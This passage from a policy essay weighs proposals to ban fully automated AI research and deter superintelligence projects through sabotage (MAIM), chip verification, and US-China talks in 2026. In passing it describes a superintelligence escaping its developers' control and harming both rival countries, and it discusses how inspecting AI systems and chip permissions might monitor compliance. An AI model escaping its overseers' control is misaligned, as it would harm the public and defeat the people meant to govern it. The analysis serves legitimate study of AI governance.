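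Suppose a secret project to build superintelligence would take 36 months with today's chips and methods. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and better methods halve the compute needed every year, each year of permitted competition makes the project four times as fast. It would take nine months after one year, about ten weeks after two, and seventeen days after three. A real project would hit other delays, and the doubling times are only for illustration. But inspectors who needed three months to confirm a violation and respond would have ample time at the start and too little by the third year, even if nobody had cheated. Permitted competition under the Washington Naval Treaty did not have this effect, because a battleship took years to build however many cruisers a navy owned.

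Some permitted work, such as using an existing model to read hospital scans or making drone airframes, contributes little to a breakout, but building new chip factories contributes a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both drones and chip factories, and it has a good reason for the factories: a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. But chip-making is one of the worst areas to redirect the rivalry into while a ban holds.

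### Google DeepMind's two accounts

A ban on fully automated research must distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. Parekh describes three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and AI helps. In the second, where he thinks the industry is now, AI does most of the work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor alone.

Google DeepMind's statements show how hard it is to place even one company on this scale. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that, according to the company, AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's own index of AI ability had risen steadily, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company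 attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements may be true. AI could contribute a lot while overall progress stays steady, if each advance is harder than the last. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or have used the term more loosely. But a foreign intelligence agency trying to decide whether DeepMind was approaching a forbidden activity could have found support for either answer in statements the company made within two months.

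The word "fully" creates another difficulty. If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, research can go up to ten times as fast, and if people do a twentieth, up to twenty times. A developer could reach the tenfold speed-up that alarms Hendrycks and colleagues while still employing human researchers, and truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. It might keep a few people on mainly for that purpose, much as Japan tried to keep a carrier just light enough not to count toward its treaty limit.

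A limit on speed would address the concern behind the proposals more directly, and people inside a company can try to measure it. METR produced its estimate for Anthropic after the company agreed to an outside assessment. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside every frontier company. They could report to their own government, but a rival government would have to trust them or send its own. Neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its best laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might one day inspect code on the spot and report only whether a project complied. That might work, but both governments would first have to trust the inspecting AI.

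### Would vague red lines work?

Several critics think MAIM cannot deter anyone without a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research is a useful red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how bad it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify what they would not tolerate as they went along, and use minor sabotage as a signal if talking failed.

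The comparison with cyberattacks does not work very well. Everybody would notice if the American power grid went down, and a country can easily avoid attacking it. Companies are moving towards automated research gradually and in private, for commercial reasons they would have anyway. A vague line may persuade a cautious developer to stay well back, but it also leaves a frightened rival, who may have poor information, to decide whether to attack. The Soviet and American governments argued for six years about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though satellites could photograph it. They had time to argue because one radar posed little immediate danger.

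Jason Ross Arnold and a group led by Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have raised this danger of attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger exists but blame it on the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They are partly right, because governments would spy on each other's projects and consider sabotage even if no one had named the practice, and clearer signals might make mistakes rarer.

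David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement, argues that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin, which would bring them closer to his proposal.

Rehman's group also doubts that the threat is severe enough to deter. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values success at 100, giving up at 0 and failure through sabotage at −10. It should go ahead if it thinks its chance of success is more than about 9 per cent. If failure would also bring attacks on other things it values, lowering the value of failure to −100, it needs a chance above 50 per cent. This is why the ladder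 of threats has to reach beyond data centres, and why it is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even when the threat of it fails to deter, because it slows the project, forces the developer to spend money on protection and reveals how determined its government is.

### Counting chips that do everything

The National Institute for Public Policy objects that arms control's usual method of counting and capping weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology. Unlike a missile silo, which has one use, a data centre has thousands, most of them harmless, and new software can change its capabilities overnight.

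Hendrycks and colleagues would answer by comparing chips to uranium, which governments track even though it can fuel power stations as well as bombs. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical, hard to make and important to the result. The comparison is helpful for keeping chips away from terrorists, which is mostly how the paper uses it, but weaker for a limit between great powers. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its level of enrichment, whereas the same chip can switch from serving customers to training a model within a day. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability also halves every few months, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

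Special features in the chips might restore some of the difference. The paper suggests that chips could require permission to switch from running models to training them, or to connect with more than an approved number of other chips. Inspectors could then check the permissions as well as the number of chips. This would be a qualitative limit, like the ABM Treaty's rules on radars. However, the owners would physically possess the chips, and a government preparing a breakout would have a strong reason to look for a way around the restrictions. The institute's objection is therefore a good one against a cap fixed for ten years, but it does not rule out limits that governments revise often and combine with inspections of how the chips are used.

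### Why rivals might accept a narrow limit

The best argument for forbidding only the last steps to superintelligence is that governments might agree to it, since they could keep medical research, commercial software and most military uses of AI. The ban on blinding lasers seems to have succeeded partly because it left armies with a milder alternative.

Each side could also expect to do well in the competition that remained. The United States is ahead in chips and models, while Hendrycks and colleagues note that many countries depend on China for drone and robot parts. If American officials expected to win in software and Chinese officials in machines, both could be right, and both could sign. The two countries also share a danger that the navies of 1922 did not, because a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as well as its rival.

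Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that countries growing rich from ordinary AI would become less willing to take risks. After a period of better relations, they imagine a slow attempt at automated research under international supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

However, the country in the lead has the most to give up. By Maurer's first rule, the United States should not limit a technology in which it is decisively ahead, but it missed the chance of a MIRV ban partly because of similar reasoning. A lead of seven or eight months may not be decisive enough to justify repeating that mistake, and it is short enough for Chinese officials to think they might win the race.

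Narrower limits are also more fragile. They leave more AI work open, which makes them easier for governments to accept but brings everyone to the edge of what is forbidden sooner. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would probably delay superintelligence the longest if countries obeyed it, but it is also the hardest to imagine them signing. Amodei's waiting period is much more likely to become law in one country, but it would only delay superintelligence. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's judgement that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree.

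### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have begun discussing AI, but not yet a limit of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human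 control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

None of these accounts mentions a cap on training, a rule about automated research or any form of inspection. Bessent's point is about the use of AI in war, which all three proposals would leave mostly unrestricted. China's phrase could in principle cover automated research, since an AI that designs its own successor is a clear example of AI beyond human control. But a company could say that a human was in control if one employee approved every step.

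The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. It would give a government somewhere to ask about a suspicious data centre or an attack it could not trace. The Standing Consultative Commission did this work for the ABM Treaty, but unlike the new channel, it had a detailed text to interpret.

Amodei supports the channel and wants further cooperation with China, while keeping the export controls. These aims conflict, because giving up the controls is the most obvious concession the United States could offer in exchange for Chinese limits, as it offered Japan limits on Pacific bases in 1922.

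Time may be a bigger obstacle to a ban than its terms. The ABM Treaty came almost five years after McNamara raised the subject with Kosygin, while the opportunity to ban MIRV tests lasted only about two years. According to The Straits Times, Amodei told readers in November that AI models might be able to build their successors on their own "in the near future". If he is right, a ban that took as long to negotiate as the ABM Treaty would probably come too late.
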